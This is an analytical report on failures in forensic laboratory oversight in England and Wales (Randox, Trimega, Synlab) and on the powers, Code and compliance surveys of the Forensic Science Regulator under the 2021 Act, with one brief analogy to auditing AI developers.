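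### Altered data at Randox and Trimega

In January 2017 somebody raised a concern about Randox Testing Services' data in a drug-driving case. The company investigated, concluded that someone had manipulated quality-control data, and told the police, UKAS and the Regulator. Greater Manchester Police arrested two people who worked at the company's Manchester laboratory. The laboratory's UKAS accreditation was suspended on 21 March.

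A laboratory should reject or rerun a batch when its quality-control sample gives the wrong reading, but altering that reading can make a failed batch look sound. The National Police Chiefs' Council's *Coordinated police operation underway to retest manipulated forensic tests* (2017) stressed that there was no evidence of tampering with the blood samples themselves, and that early retests had confirmed the vast majority of original results. But the Regulator advised against relying on any of Randox's forensic toxicology results, because nobody could rule out manipulation in a given case.

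Several outside groups had examined the laboratory before then. Home Office buyers visited the site and assessed its accreditation and quality before it won a place on the national purchasing framework in 2012, according to Parallel Parliament's *Randox Testing Services* (2017). The company pointed out that UKAS had failed to identify the manipulation in numerous audits, and that other forensic providers and defence experts had missed it too. The company had an interest in spreading the blame, but Tully also accepted that the usual quality checks had not found the manipulation.

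Randox was accredited to ISO/IEC 17025 but not to the Regulator's own codes, which required laboratories to separate certain responsibilities between staff. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee reported that a lack of such separation appeared to have contributed to the manipulation. Accreditation to the codes might therefore have made it harder, though staff who collude can evade such a rule.

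There had also been an earlier warning, when a family court criticised the work of Trimega Laboratories. Nobody passed the criticism to an oversight body, and there was no central record of it. The Regulator's remit covered only criminal cases. Trimega went into administration in April 2014, almost three years before anyone raised the alarm at Randox. All seven people who eventually came under suspicion had worked at Trimega, and three of them later worked at Randox. Tully told MPs that the problem had spread from the family courts to the criminal courts.

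Police first thought the manipulation affected 484 Randox samples. By May 2017 the figure was over 6,000, and by December 2018 it had reached more than 10,500 cases from 42 police forces. About three-quarters were traffic cases, but the rest included sexual offences, violent crime and unexplained deaths. The police also looked into 17,000 Trimega results. According to the Northern Ireland Department of Justice's *Toxicology tests in court proceedings*, the authorities took the precaution of treating most Randox drug tests from 2013 to 2017, and all Trimega tests from 2010 to 2014, as potentially unreliable. If the manipulation went on for nearly that long, several rounds of assessment failed to detect it.

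Retesting took years. Chemistry World reported at the end of 2018 that scientists had re-analysed about 2,700 Randox cases and that about 4,200 samples had yet to be retested. More than 40 drivers had convictions overturned, and prosecutors or police dropped about 50 other drug-driving cases. As with Synlab, many drivers will never know whether the original result was right, because cannabis in particular degrades quickly in stored samples.

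Greater Manchester Police ended the inquiry in November 2024, saying it could not afford to go through all the material it had recovered (BBC, *Police drop drug-testing probe over lack of funds*). Nobody has stood trial and the seven suspects face no further action, so the manipulation remains an allegation. The force might reopen the case if it finds the money and technology.

The Regulator had no legal power to investigate in 2017 and waited for the police to finish. Almost eight years after the discovery, Pugh said in *Regulator's notification 07-2024* (Forensic Science Regulator, 2024) that he was trying to get the police material to learn from it. Detectives need evidence that will convict an individual, whereas a regulator mainly needs to know how the checks failed, which usually takes less proof. A Regulator with powers to demand information could perhaps have found that out during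 the police inquiry.

### Why assessors can miss so much

Assessors see only a sample of a laboratory's work and staff. Katherine Monnery, a forensic specialist at UKAS, told the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee in December 2018 that assessors pick finished cases at random and read the records, but also ask the laboratory to prepare some records in advance.

An illustrative calculation, not taken from UKAS, shows how much a sample can miss. Suppose a fraction p of a laboratory's files contain a fault, and an assessor reads n files chosen at random from a large archive and recognises every fault in them. The chance that one file is clean is 1−p, so the chance that all n are clean is (1−p)^n.

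| Share of files with a fault | Chance of seeing none in 10 files | In 30 files | In 100 files |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 74% | 37% |
| 5% | 60% | 21% | 0.6% |
| 20% | 11% | 0.1% | almost zero |

An assessor who reads 30 files will probably catch a fault that affects one file in 20 but probably miss one that affects one in 100. In a laboratory that handles 5,000 cases a year, the rarer fault still affects 50 cases a year. Assessors may also read only a few files for any one test, because they have to divide their time among everything the laboratory does.

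Concealment makes faults much harder to find by sampling, because the assessor can read a bad file and see nothing wrong with it. If the assessor recognises a bad file only with probability d, the chance of missing the problem becomes (1−pd)^n. In the laboratory with faults in 5% of its files, if the faults are hidden well enough that the assessor spots only one in ten, the chance of finding nothing in 30 files rises from 21% to 86%. The assessor would have to read about 600 files instead of 59 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one fault. If the forgery is perfect, d is zero and reading more files does not help.

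The same arithmetic would apply to an AI authority that checked a developer by reading a sample of its test records, though this is an inference that does not appear in the forensic sources. The authority would need to consider how easily a developer could disguise a bad record, as well as how many records to read.

The weakness at Synlab lay in the method and affected the drug-driving work as a whole, so small samples don't explain what happened there. Someone who knew what to look for could have found it in any file. UKAS found part of the problem in June 2019 but accepted the correction, and it did not look at this work in July 2020. The Regulator could not establish whether an on-site assessment that month would have found the fault.

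Another weakness is that a laboratory normally knows weeks ahead which activities the assessors intend to watch, so staff can tidy up or put their most careful colleague on the bench. Monnery said that UKAS did not routinely arrive unannounced. It had tried a round of routine unannounced visits three or four years earlier, and these raised no significant concerns. That would have been in about 2014 or 2015, within the period for which the authorities later distrusted Randox's drug tests, but Monnery did not say whether Randox was among the laboratories visited. Unannounced visits prevent last-minute preparation, but they don't expose a false record made months before.

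Assessors also spend more effort on a laboratory's systems than on whether its answers are right. Good systems make correct answers more likely, but checking the answers requires sending in samples whose content is known. Laboratories already take part in such proficiency tests, but they usually know which samples are tests and can take extra care. Synlab's results in these tests did not give the independent adviser full confidence in its casework. The adviser suggested considering double-blind tests, in which the laboratory can't tell the test sample from a real one. Key's spiked samples had already shown how useful this can be, since they exposed a problem that Synlab then explained away.

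Even blind samples might not have caught the alleged manipulation at Randox, because most of the retested results were right and it was the supporting data that was false. To detect false supporting data, an auditor has to trace a case back to the instrument's raw output, and the instrument's software has to record who changed what.

After the affair, Tully asked other toxicology laboratories to carry out audits, and the Forensic Science Regulator's *Data Audit Findings* (2019) listed the weak points they found. These included spreadsheets that staff could change after entering the data, instrument computers whose clocks could be reset, and logins shared by several people. The next version of Tully's codes added a requirement that laboratories identify and protect every point where someone could corrupt or alter data. She also observed, correctly, that internal audits go deeper than accreditation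 visits, but a laboratory's own auditors may be colleagues of the people they are checking.

### UKAS's reply, and the badge

UKAS changed its practice after both affairs. Tully told MPs in 2018 that it planned to vary its inspections so that laboratories could not predict them, and to trace more individual cases back to the raw data. After Synlab, UKAS conducted its own review and introduced a three-month review for laboratories that regain accreditation after a suspension. Gantley told the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee that by December 2025 UKAS had also changed its agreement with laboratories to improve the reporting of serious errors, and was meeting the Regulator every week to review them. These changes are sensible and address the poor communication that Pugh's review criticised, but there is no published evidence yet of how many more faults they find.

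At the same hearing Lord Stern asked whether the accreditation system was fit for purpose when so much police work remained outside it. Gantley answered that the police units outside the system had not yet shown that they could meet the requirements. This is a reasonable defence of accreditation where those units are concerned, because it never covered their work. The defence doesn't apply to Synlab, which UKAS had judged to meet the requirements.

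Pugh held the laboratories partly responsible. He said that some "chase the badge", meaning they pursue accreditation superficially and fail, or build a management system far too complicated for their work. Gantley agreed that organisations that see accreditation as a badge miss the chance to improve their science.

Pugh was answering a question about funding, though, and he described Synlab as a perfectly reputable company that had not realised how closely the courts would examine its results. Synlab had also hired an outside toxicologist to help establish its methods, which a company interested only in the certificate might not have done.

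The criticism applies better to the people who relied on Synlab. Synlab's contract with Key required accreditation but contained little about managing scientific risk, and the police buyers checked, among other things, that Synlab held the appropriate accreditation. The Regulator later asked how the buyers had weighed the risk of using a newcomer, but he could not get any record of the decision. Pugh's review recommended that buyers consider a probationary period for any new laboratory, with limited volumes of live casework and an audit before the laboratory takes on more.

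## What the 2021 Act and the Code require

The 2021 Act lets the Regulator demand information from a forensic provider and order the provider to put its work right or stop. Both powers depend on what the Regulator believes about risk, so breaking the Code is not enough by itself to trigger either.

The Act came into force in stages. It became law on 29 April 2021, but the duty to write a Code and the power to demand information did not begin until 25 July 2022. The Home Office's *The Forensic Science Regulator Act 2021 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2023* (2023) brought the power to issue orders into force on 2 October 2023, the day the Code took effect. The Regulator therefore could not make a laboratory stop work for more than two years after the Act became law.

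### Making the Code

The *Forensic Science Regulator Act 2021* requires the Regulator to write a code of practice after consulting representatives of those the code will apply to. The Home Secretary must then approve the draft, and both Houses of Parliament must vote for it. Any later change goes through the same steps.

Version 2 of the Code took effect on 2 October 2025, about 20 months after the Regulator opened the first consultation in February 2024. The consultation received about 1,230 comments from 96 respondents, 64 of them in law enforcement, according to the Forensic Science Regulator's *Annual Report 25 July 2024* (2026). The Home Secretary approved the draft in March 2025, a Commons committee debated it on 28 April (Hansard, 2025), and both Houses had approved it by mid-May.

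This procedure gives the rules Parliament's authority and gives laboratories time to prepare, but it is slow for a field whose methods keep changing. Guidance is quicker because it needs no vote. The Code also lets the Regulator suspend a requirement, even one for accreditation, by publishing a report, but adding a binding requirement takes another vote in Parliament.

Section 4 of the Act makes the Code admissible as evidence in criminal and civil cases, and a court may take a breach into account. Breaking the Code is not an offence, and nobody can sue a provider for the breach alone.

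The Regulator must also report on each year's work "as soon as reasonably practicable" after the year ends, and the Home Secretary must lay the report before Parliament. The Act sets no fixed deadline and no penalty for lateness. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Annual Report 25 July 2023* (2025), which covers the year to July 2024, reached Parliament in July 2025, and the next one also took about a year. By the time a report is published, the courts may have relied for many months on forensic work criticised in it.

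### Demanding information

Section 5 lets the Regulator investigate when it has reason to believe that a provider may be creating a substantial risk of harming a criminal investigation or the course of justice in court. The Regulator can then send the provider a written notice requiring documents or other information, including oral answers, by a set date.

The provider cannot cite a duty of confidence as a reason to refuse. It can withhold anything that data protection or surveillance law forbids it to disclose, and anything that the High Court could not make it produce. The High Court exception presumably protects legally privileged material, which would matter most to defence experts, because much of what they write is advice for a solicitor preparing a case.

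If the provider refuses without such a reason, the Regulator can ask a court for an injunction ordering the provider to comply. Disobeying an injunction is contempt of court, which a judge can punish with a fine or prison.

On the Act's wording, the Regulator can make this demand only of the provider under suspicion, not of UKAS, the police force that bought the work or a former employee who knows what happened. The Code partly makes up for this by requiring accredited providers to sign a waiver that allows UKAS to share what it knows but does not oblige it to.

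The Regulator also needs grounds for suspicion before asking for information under section 5. The power therefore looks unsuitable for routine questions, such as the survey in which the Regulator asks providers how far they comply with the Code. A provider that nobody has complained about could probably ignore the survey without much legal risk.

### Compliance notices, certificates and appeals

A compliance notice lists one or more steps that a provider must take and sets a deadline. It can also ban the provider from carrying on a named activity in England and Wales until the Regulator is satisfied. To issue a notice under section 6, the Regulator must believe that the provider *is* creating a substantial risk, which is a stricter test than the reason to believe that it *may* be, required for a demand for information under section 5. The notice must give the Regulator's reasons, and the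 Regulator can change or cancel it at any time.

Both sections use the present tense, which suits a laboratory that is still carrying out the activity. It is less clear that the Regulator could use them to find out what went wrong at a laboratory that has already stopped, as Synlab had by the time its reviewers began.

A provider that has taken the required steps can apply for a completion certificate. The Regulator has 14 days to issue it or refuse with reasons, and must issue it once satisfied that the provider has taken the steps. A certificate covering only some of the steps lifts only the part of the notice that relates to them.

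The provider can appeal against the notice, a change to the notice or the refusal of a certificate. Appeals go to the First-tier Tribunal, an independent body that hears challenges to many kinds of official decision. To succeed, the provider must show that the Regulator got the facts or the law wrong or acted unreasonably. In an appeal against a notice, it can also argue that a particular step or ban is unreasonable. The enforcement policy of the Forensic Science Regulator (2024) gives a provider 28 days to appeal against a notice, and the tribunal can extend this deadline.

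The tribunal can confirm, cancel or change a notice, or send the decision back to the Regulator. The notice stays in force during an appeal unless the tribunal suspends it. This seems a sensible compromise, because automatic suspension could let an unsafe laboratory carry on for months, while a ban that nobody could suspend might ruin a competent small firm before its appeal was heard.

If a provider ignores a notice, the Regulator's remedy is again an injunction. A notice can harm the provider well before then, because it counts as an adverse finding that experts must disclose to the court. The Crown Prosecution Service's guidance for its lawyers, *Forensic Science Regulator Act 2021 and the Forensic Science Regulator’s Code*, tells them to treat evidence subject to a notice "with great caution". A police force that expects prosecutors to distrust the results has little reason to keep buying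 them, so a notice might end a company's business in that activity even if it imposed no ban.

### Why a breach is not enough

Under the Act, the Regulator's decision to serve a notice depends on whether there is a substantial risk. The Regulator may take a breach of the Code into account, but a breach alone is not enough.

The Act does not define "substantial". The Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2025), the full text of version 2 of the Code, interprets it as any risk that is more than theoretical or remote, although in everyday use the word suggests a large risk. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Draft statutory code of practice* used "more than theoretical". Under either wording, the Regulator should find a notice fairly easy to justify, since most unvalidated methods could plausibly give a wrong answer in a real case. Both Houses approved the Code with this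 interpretation in it, which helps the Regulator. But the Code cannot change what the Act means, so a provider could ask the tribunal to rule that the interpretation is wrong in law. No provider had been able to do so by July 2025, because the Regulator had not yet served a notice.

One argument for the risk test is that many breaches do no harm, because even a small fault makes a laboratory non-compliant. The CPS gives the example of a laboratory that moves to a new building and needs fresh accreditation there, although its staff and methods are the same. For most kinds of work, ordering it to stop would delay trials without making any result more reliable.

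Speed estimation from video is a stronger example. The Code has required accreditation for this work since October 2023, but the Regulator found 48 organisations involved in it and none that met the requirement. In the summer of 2026 UKAS was still inviting organisations to join a project to develop the accreditation, so providers probably had no practical way to comply.

The risk test may also encourage providers to report their own quality problems. Providers themselves reported 77% of the 183 problems referred to the Regulator in the year to July 2025. They might report fewer if admitting a breach were enough to justify an order against them.

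These arguments are weaker than they look, because a regulator with the power to act on any breach could still choose to ignore the harmless ones. A breach is also much easier to prove than a risk. Anyone can check whether a laboratory holds accreditation for a test, but judging the risk means examining each laboratory's methods and records. For speed estimation, the Regulator had to assess the organisations one by one.

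Another objection is that a provider can stay in breach for years if nobody shows that its work is risky. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Declarations of compliance and non-compliance with the code of practice* (2024) warns that repeatedly declaring non-compliance is not a long-term alternative to compliance, but the Act does not make persistent non-compliance a separate ground for a notice.

The test is easiest to defend when the Regulator wants to ban an activity, since a ban can close a business and deprive a trial of evidence. It is harder to defend for a demand for information, which burdens the provider far less and which the Regulator may need to judge the risk at all. This is a judgement from the text of the Act, not from the forensic sources. A lower threshold for information than for orders would have been better, and the Act's wording, "may be" for information and "is" for orders,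 makes it only slightly lower.

### What the Act leaves out

The Act does not provide for fines and creates no offences. An injunction can make a provider do something or stop doing it, but it does not penalise past conduct. A laboratory that used an unsafe method for five years and corrected it as soon as the Regulator wrote to it would face no penalty under the Act, though it might lose customers.

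The Act also does not give the Regulator a right to enter a laboratory, watch staff at work or take samples away. The Regulator can demand copies of records, but if staff have falsified the records, the copies will be false too. The Regulator still relies on UKAS to see the work itself, unless the laboratory agrees to a visit.

Nobody needs a licence to start doing forensic work, and the Act does not create a register of providers. Someone can sell forensic examinations without ever having contacted UKAS or the Regulator, and the Regulator may find out only when something goes wrong.

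The powers to investigate and give orders do not bind the Crown, so government departments and their laboratories are largely exempt. The Act expressly denies this exemption to the police, who could otherwise have argued for it. According to the Home Office's explanatory notes, the Regulator acts on behalf of the Crown, which may explain why Parliament did not let one part of the Crown take another to court. If a government laboratory does poor work, the Regulator can advise it, tell the responsible minister and publish the advice. With these laboratories, the Regulator relies on persuasion, almost as it did before 2021.

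The Act applies only to criminal work for now. The Home Secretary can extend it with Parliament's approval, and the Home Office had the civil courts in mind. Until then, the Regulator's remit does not cover testing hair for drugs in family cases, as Trimega did. Section 10 does improve the sharing of warnings, because it lets the Regulator pass information to the police, the courts and other public bodies even where a duty of confidence applies.

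### What the Code covers

The Code defines 51 forensic science activities. It applied to 34 of them at first and has applied to 36 since October 2025. The two additions are the medical examination of people who report sexual offences and cell site analysis, which estimates where a phone was from the masts it used. The Regulator cannot investigate or give orders about the other 15, which include examining fire scenes, analysing speech recordings and managing forensic databases. The Code therefore does not require the Home Office to meet the standard it declined to meet for the DNA database when Tully was Regulator.

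In at least one field, the change to a statutory Code loosened the rules. The last non-statutory codes required collision investigators to get accredited by October 2022, starting with at least one region or site. That requirement disappeared because the statutory Code does not apply to collision investigation as such, though it does apply when a collision investigator estimates a speed from video.

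The Code also leaves out case review, in which one expert checks another's work, usually for the defence. Pugh wrote in his last annual report that the people who do this are mostly sole traders with insecure funding, and that regulating them now could destroy the service. That is a fair reason to wait, but until the Code covers case review, the experts who check prosecution evidence may have no quality standard to meet.

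For the activities it covers, the Code requires any provider with two or more practitioners to name a senior accountable individual who answers for quality. This person must be at the level of a company director or a chief officer of police and have the authority to spend money on fixing faults. Sole practitioners hold the role themselves. The provider must give the Regulator the person's name and report any change within 30 days. Tully had complained that chief officers did not treat quality as a priority. The rule at least makes quality one named officer's job, but the Act attaches no personal penalty to the role.

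Providers must also report any substandard work of their own that could affect an investigation or a trial, cause adverse public comment or harm the public interest. Examples in the Code include a failed proficiency test, a lost exhibit and criticism from a judge. The provider must report as soon as it has confirmed a quality failure, without waiting for a long internal review. The Regulator alone decides how serious the legal risk is.

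A provider that loses its accreditation, or has it suspended, must work out which cases are affected and, if the loss or suspension puts it in breach, tell the Regulator why it happened. The same applies when a subcontractor loses its accreditation or has it suspended. Key Forensic Services would have had this duty in 2019, when its subcontractor Synlab suspended its own accreditation, if the Code had then been in force. The weakness is that a provider willing to hide a fault can also fail to report it.

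### Declaring compliance

A forensic practitioner must state in each report meant for court whether the work complied with the Code. The answer must be yes or no. If a laboratory is accredited to test for cocaine but not ketamine, and a report covers both drugs, the practitioner must declare non-compliance and explain in an annex that it concerns only the ketamine. A laboratory that meets ISO/IEC 17025 but has not had the Code added to its accreditation must also declare non-compliance.

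The annex must address whether the practitioner is competent, the method is valid and documented, and the equipment and surroundings are suitable. Practitioners answer yes or no to each item on the Regulator's standard form and must explain any no. The guidance advises them not to write that they are "working towards accreditation", because a court cannot tell from that phrase what the laboratory has already done.

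Early reports that only help the police with their enquiries need no declaration, which leaves out much forensic work because forensic work is mainly used as intelligence. The declaration also relies on practitioners to describe their own work, to the best of their "knowledge and belief", and the CPS tells prosecutors that they can normally take it as true. Where the Code requires accreditation, a false claim to hold it would be easy to expose, but a claim that a method is valid is much harder to check when no assessor has seen the validation.

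Accreditation by UKAS is the usual route to compliance, but the Code allows others:

- For some routine CCTV work, police can follow the national police framework instead of most of the Code's technical requirements.
- When the police need to classify a gun urgently to keep a suspect in custody, someone without accreditation can do it, provided that an accredited practitioner examines the gun afterwards.
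- A laboratory can use a method outside its accreditation if it does so no more than once every three months. It must still validate the method and show that its staff are competent.
- A specialist from outside forensic science, such as a glass manufacturer's engineer, can give evidence under a lighter set of rules. These also require a validated method.

Version 2 adds a temporary exception by dropping the accreditation requirement for crime scenes until April 2027.

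### A laboratory with an unvalidated method

Suppose a private laboratory estimates vehicle speeds from CCTV footage but has never tested its method. In one collision case it reports that a car was doing 32 miles per hour in a 30 limit. If its timing of the car over 10 metres was a tenth of a second too short, the car was really doing 28.

The laboratory then fails a proficiency test. Poor results in such tests prompted the Regulator's real inquiry into speed estimation in October 2023. The Code obliges the laboratory to report its failure, but it does not, and an employee tells the Regulator instead. The Regulator's office starts by asking for the laboratory's records, because its policy is to settle most problems through dialogue. The laboratory replies that its case files are confidential.

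The failed test gives the Regulator reason to believe there may be a substantial risk, so the next step is to issue a section 5 notice requesting the validation records and a list of affected cases within, say, three weeks. The laboratory can no longer use confidentiality as an excuse, and if it still refuses, the Regulator can seek an injunction. The enforcement policy also allows the Regulator to issue a compliance notice when a provider ignores a request. A provider could challenge a compliance notice based only on its silence, since the Regulator must believe that the work itself is risky, but in this case the Regulator also has the test results.

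The records the laboratory sends contain no validation of its method. The Regulator still does not have to serve a notice. In the real inquiry, organisations that had made good progress and were managing the risks could carry on under monitoring. This laboratory has no safeguards, so the Regulator serves a compliance notice that bans speed estimates until the laboratory has validated its method and arranged for a second analyst to check each result.

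The laboratory appeals, arguing that a total ban is unreasonable because dividing distance by time is sound physics. It is right about the physics, but the errors come from choosing the wrong pixels or misjudging the interval between frames. The tribunal might uphold the order to validate but limit the ban to recorders whose timing the laboratory has not checked. If the laboratory ignored the ban, the Regulator would have to seek a court injunction, and the laboratory could be punished for contempt only if it defied that injunction.

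Some months later the laboratory finishes its tests and applies for a completion certificate. The Regulator issues it within 14 days and the notice lapses. But the laboratory still has no accreditation for the work, so its practitioners must keep declaring non-compliance. They may also have to continue disclosing the old notice to the courts.

The driver's case could reach court before any of this happens. The expert would have to declare non-compliance in the report, and a model report from the police service's FCN already includes such a declaration for speed estimates. The annex to the expert's report would show that nobody had validated the method. The defence could also cite *Regulator's notification 02-2024* (Forensic Science Regulator, 2024), which warned users of speed estimates to examine them carefully.

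The judge can still admit the estimate and let the parties argue about its weight, or can exclude it. No court had ruled on the Code when the CPS wrote its guidance, but the CPS expected courts to consider how reliable the evidence is, how much of the case depends on it and whether another expert disputes it.

The driver's margin over the limit would also matter. If the laboratory had reported 60 miles per hour over the same 10 metres, allowing for a timing error of a tenth of a second would lower the estimate only to about 47. A judge might more readily admit the laboratory's estimate as evidence of speeding, although without validation nobody can be sure the error is that small.

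A ruling against the estimate would apply only to that trial, and the laboratory could use the same method in the next one, whereas a ban from the Regulator would stop the laboratory from using it in any case. A ban could also keep an expert from testifying, because presenting evidence can itself be a forensic science activity. Some practitioners whom Amoako and McCartney interviewed had feared that the Regulator would end up deciding what evidence a court could hear. The Act makes that possible, but only through a ban that the provider can appeal against.

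If the judge criticised the laboratory, the laboratory would have to report the criticism to the Regulator, which could lead to an investigation. But somebody would first have to challenge the estimate. A defendant whose solicitor overlooks the annex, or cannot find an expert at legal aid rates, may not benefit from the declaration.

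## What changed after the Code came into force

When Gary Pugh became Regulator in May 2021, nobody could tell him whom he regulated, and there was no list or register, he told the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee in December 2025. He therefore began by surveying providers, and his surveys are still the main evidence on whether the Code has changed anything.

### Counting the providers

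A pilot survey in October 2022 asked organisations about the activities in the draft Code. The full survey followed in June 2023, four months before the Code took effect and providers' legal duties began. According to the Forensic Science Regulator's annual report for 2023–24, the full survey went to 165 organisations and 105 replied. Most of the 60 that did not reply were small, and the Regulator believed they did work the Code did not yet cover. Further enquiries raised the number known to carry out at least one activity under the Code from 77 to 90.

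For each activity, the Regulator's office calculated an "indicative compliance" figure, which is roughly the share of casework that providers say they do in line with the Code. The figure is weighted by the number of cases. If one laboratory handles 900 cases in compliance and two others handle 50 each out of compliance, the activity scores 90%, although two of the three providers fall short. Pugh told practitioners in an October 2024 speech that nobody had validated the providers' 2023 answers (Forensic Science Regulator, *Conference 2024*, 2025).

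Police forces' answers about digital work mostly covered the main digital unit. Some of those units volunteered that colleagues elsewhere in the force were ignoring the rules, which Pugh had not expected anyone to tell a regulator. He ran a second digital survey in March 2025, covering the year to July 2024. This time he wrote to each force's senior accountable individual, the officer accountable for quality under the Code, and asked about everyone who did digital work. Responses about data from storage devices, such as phones and computers, rose from 58 to 77. In some forces, people would answer only if Pugh kept the information from another unit in the same force.

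Pugh told the Lords committee that overall digital compliance fell once he could see these units. The published figures are more mixed. Compliance for the main task, recovering data with an off-the-shelf tool, rose from 19% to 37%, but it fell for three of the 11 tasks surveyed, including the analysis of location records. The share of units that said they had validated their methods dropped from 83% to 62%. The share reporting competent practitioners fell from 94% to 74%, but stayed just above 90% among the main digital units. The drop therefore came mostly from units that the first survey had missed, and that survey had made police digital work look better run than it was.

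### The 2023 and 2025 surveys compared

The next survey of every activity opened on 8 August 2025 and covered the year to 24 July 2025, when version 1 of the Code applied. It ran on a new online platform, because organisations had complained that the old form made them answer questions about every activity in turn. The Forensic Science Regulator's office signed up 136 organisations to the platform, and 80 of them (59%) submitted answers. The response rate was 64% in 2023, so the new legal duties did not make providers more willing to answer.

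| Indicative compliance | Activities in 2023 | Activities in 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very high (90% or more) | 12 | 13 | up 1 |
| High (75–89%) | 10 | 6 | down 4 |
| Medium (50–74%) | 5 | 7 | up 2 |
| Low (25–49%) | 3 | 4 | up 1 |
| Very low (below 25%) | 4 | 3 | down 1 |
| Total | 34 | 33 | down 1 |

The number of activities fell from 34 to 33 because nobody reported doing taggant analysis (the detection of chemical markers used to tag property or offenders) in 2025. Of the other 33, 12 moved up at least one band, nine moved down and 12 stayed in the same band. The share in the top two bands fell from 65% to 58%. On these figures alone, the first two years of the Code brought no general improvement.

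The activities with the lowest compliance in 2023 matter more, because police forces do them in large volumes.

| Activity | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data from storage devices | 19% | 37% | 33% |
| Specialist video work | 2% | 18% | 19% |
| Routine recovery of CCTV footage | 22% | not surveyed | 59% |
| Crime scene examination | 43% | not surveyed | 40% |

The Regulator changed the counting method between the two full surveys, judging a whole activity by a single task in 2023 and counting cases across all of its tasks in 2025. Suppose a police unit extracts data in 800 cases in compliance with the Code, and analyses data in another 200 cases outside it. Its compliance rate would be 100% if judged by extraction alone, zero if judged by analysis alone, and 80% if all the cases were counted. The Regulator's annual report suggests that the change in method may account for the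 rise in compliance in both storage-device and specialist video work.

The 2024 survey used the same task for storage devices as the 2023 survey, so the rise from 19% to 37% is closer to a fair comparison. Some of the improvement is probably real, because the survey was also taking in more of the neglected units. The drop to 33% a year later coincided with the new method and may not reflect a real change. Some forces counted devices while others counted cases, and the platform's question format could lead a unit with one non-compliant task to report everything as non-compliant.

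For specialist video work, the rise from 2% to 19% probably overstates the progress. The 2% is a share of casework, but the 18% for 2024 is the share of organisations that complied when recovering footage from a recorder removed from its CCTV system. By that second measure, compliance rose from 8% in 2023 to 18% in 2024, which is still welcome but a much smaller increase. No organisation had accreditation for the analytical half of this work, which includes speed estimation, so even a unit with accredited recovery methods had to report the activity as non-compliant.

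Other changes are too large to reflect what happened in laboratories. Compliance in examining human biological material, such as bloodstains, rose from 35% to 99.6%, but the Regulator advised caution because there was no way to assess every part of the activity. Compliance in explosives analysis fell from above 90% to below 25%. Few organisations do this work, they handle few cases, and the Regulator partly blamed the survey's questions. In handwriting analysis, the two companies in the field reported full compliance, but the overall figure fell from above 90% to 63% because one police force discovered that it had been doing such work without reporting it. The Regulator now knows more about handwriting work than before, despite the lower score.

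The figures for crime scene examination barely changed, and some forces said they had trouble producing them. Pugh had separately asked the officers responsible for scene examination what they thought of regulation. All said that examiners took longer at scenes because of the accreditation requirement, and 92% said that accreditation brought unnecessary bureaucracy. But 58% also said it helped them find quality failures that would have affected cases. Because these officers bear the burden of accreditation, their reports of its benefits are more persuasive than their complaints. Pugh responded by rewriting the requirements and suspending accreditation for scenes until April 2027, so the next survey will not be comparable for this activity either.

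### UKAS's figures

UKAS counts only the organisations it has accredited, and it does not count casework. According to Matt Gantley, the number of accredited organisations grew from 71 to 92 between 2020 and December 2025, while the share that complied with the Code went from 68% to 67%. The number of compliant organisations therefore rose from about 48 to about 62.

The change of code interrupted that growth. In March 2023, 52 organisations held accreditation that included the non-statutory codes. UKAS asked each to compare its practice with the new Code and send in evidence, and it asked 45 of them for further evidence. When the Code took effect on 2 October, 45 organisations moved to it and the other seven lost that part of their accreditation. If Gantley's percentages measure the same thing, the number of compliant organisations has since risen by about 17, though some of those may be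 among the seven that missed the date.

### Information demands, but no compliance notice

The Regulator used neither of his main powers in the year to July 2024. The First-tier Tribunal received an appeal in November 2023 but said it could not act without a compliance notice to appeal against.

In the following year Pugh issued five formal demands for information to four parties. He made two of them without first asking informally, because the material included sensitive case files and a demand under the Act gave the provider a lawful way to hand them over. The other three followed informal requests that had failed, either because the provider had stopped responding or because it turned out to need the same legal protection to share the material. All the investigations were still open in July 2025, and none had led to a compliance notice.

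Pugh's successor, Marc Bailey, did not describe any compliance notice when he gave evidence to the Lords committee that December. The Forensic Science Regulator's written evidence of 19 January 2026 to another Lords inquiry does not mention one either. The annual report for the year to July 2026 should show whether the Regulator has issued one, but if it takes as long as the last two, it will not appear until mid-2027.

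In the second half of 2025, Bailey's staff visited an organisation as part of an investigation for the first time. He initially called the visit an inspection, then corrected himself and said it was closer to a structured visit, because the Act gives him no formal power to inspect. The organisation cooperated fully. He told the committee that he would like clearer inspection powers and a scale of penalties that took account of an organisation's size, but that he could do the job without them.

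The lack of notices was partly deliberate. Pugh wrote in the Forensic Science Regulator's *Annual Report 25 July 2022* (2024) that he would generally use the powers as a last resort, so as not to discourage providers from reporting their own mistakes. That policy is reasonable for isolated errors but harder to defend where a whole field falls short of the Code, as happened with speed estimates from video.

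### Speed estimates from video

In October 2023, the month the Code took effect, Pugh learned that several organisations had done badly in a proficiency test on estimating vehicle speed from footage. These estimates can help decide whether a driver goes to prison, so he set out to identify everyone who produced them. The poor results did not prove that the organisations' casework was wrong, because such tests often include features meant to catch people out.

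By April 2024 Pugh had found 37 police organisations and 11 companies that did speed estimation. He wrote to them about the risks, reminded them that they had to report failed tests and tell the courts about any non-compliance, and asked those still doing the work to assess themselves against a list of requirements. All 11 companies continued, but 15 of the police organisations suspended the work. Pugh later told the Lords committee that they had done so immediately.

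The police and the companies probably acted differently because a force that stops can send its footage elsewhere, whereas a company that stops loses the income, though this is an inference. Bailey told the committee that other forces and private companies took over many of the cases. The suspensions therefore moved much of the work without necessarily making it more reliable, since none of the organisations that took it on met the Code's requirements either. The Regulator asked the forces that sent work out to show that they were managing this risk.

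When organisations stopped, Pugh told them to review their earlier cases, and he said that they did. He does not say in his annual reports how many estimates turned out to be wrong or whether any conviction was affected. Without those results, nobody can tell whether he prevented miscarriages of justice or interrupted work that was mostly sound.

In August 2024 Pugh took the unusual step of warning the courts directly, in a Forensic Science Regulator notification. The main problems were unvalidated methods, poorly stated margins of error and too little checking by colleagues. He said the detailed guidance "did not go down very well in some quarters". It gave defence lawyers a list of questions to ask, which was more than most would have got from a declaration of non-compliance.

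He also used the power to demand information for the first time in this inquiry, when some organisations did not supply what he had asked for. He then sorted all 48 into three groups:

- organisations that had stopped, some of which now paid others to do the work
- organisations that had made enough progress for him to believe that they did not pose a substantial risk, and that had to send him regular updates
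- organisations whose answers had not reassured him, and which might face a compliance notice.

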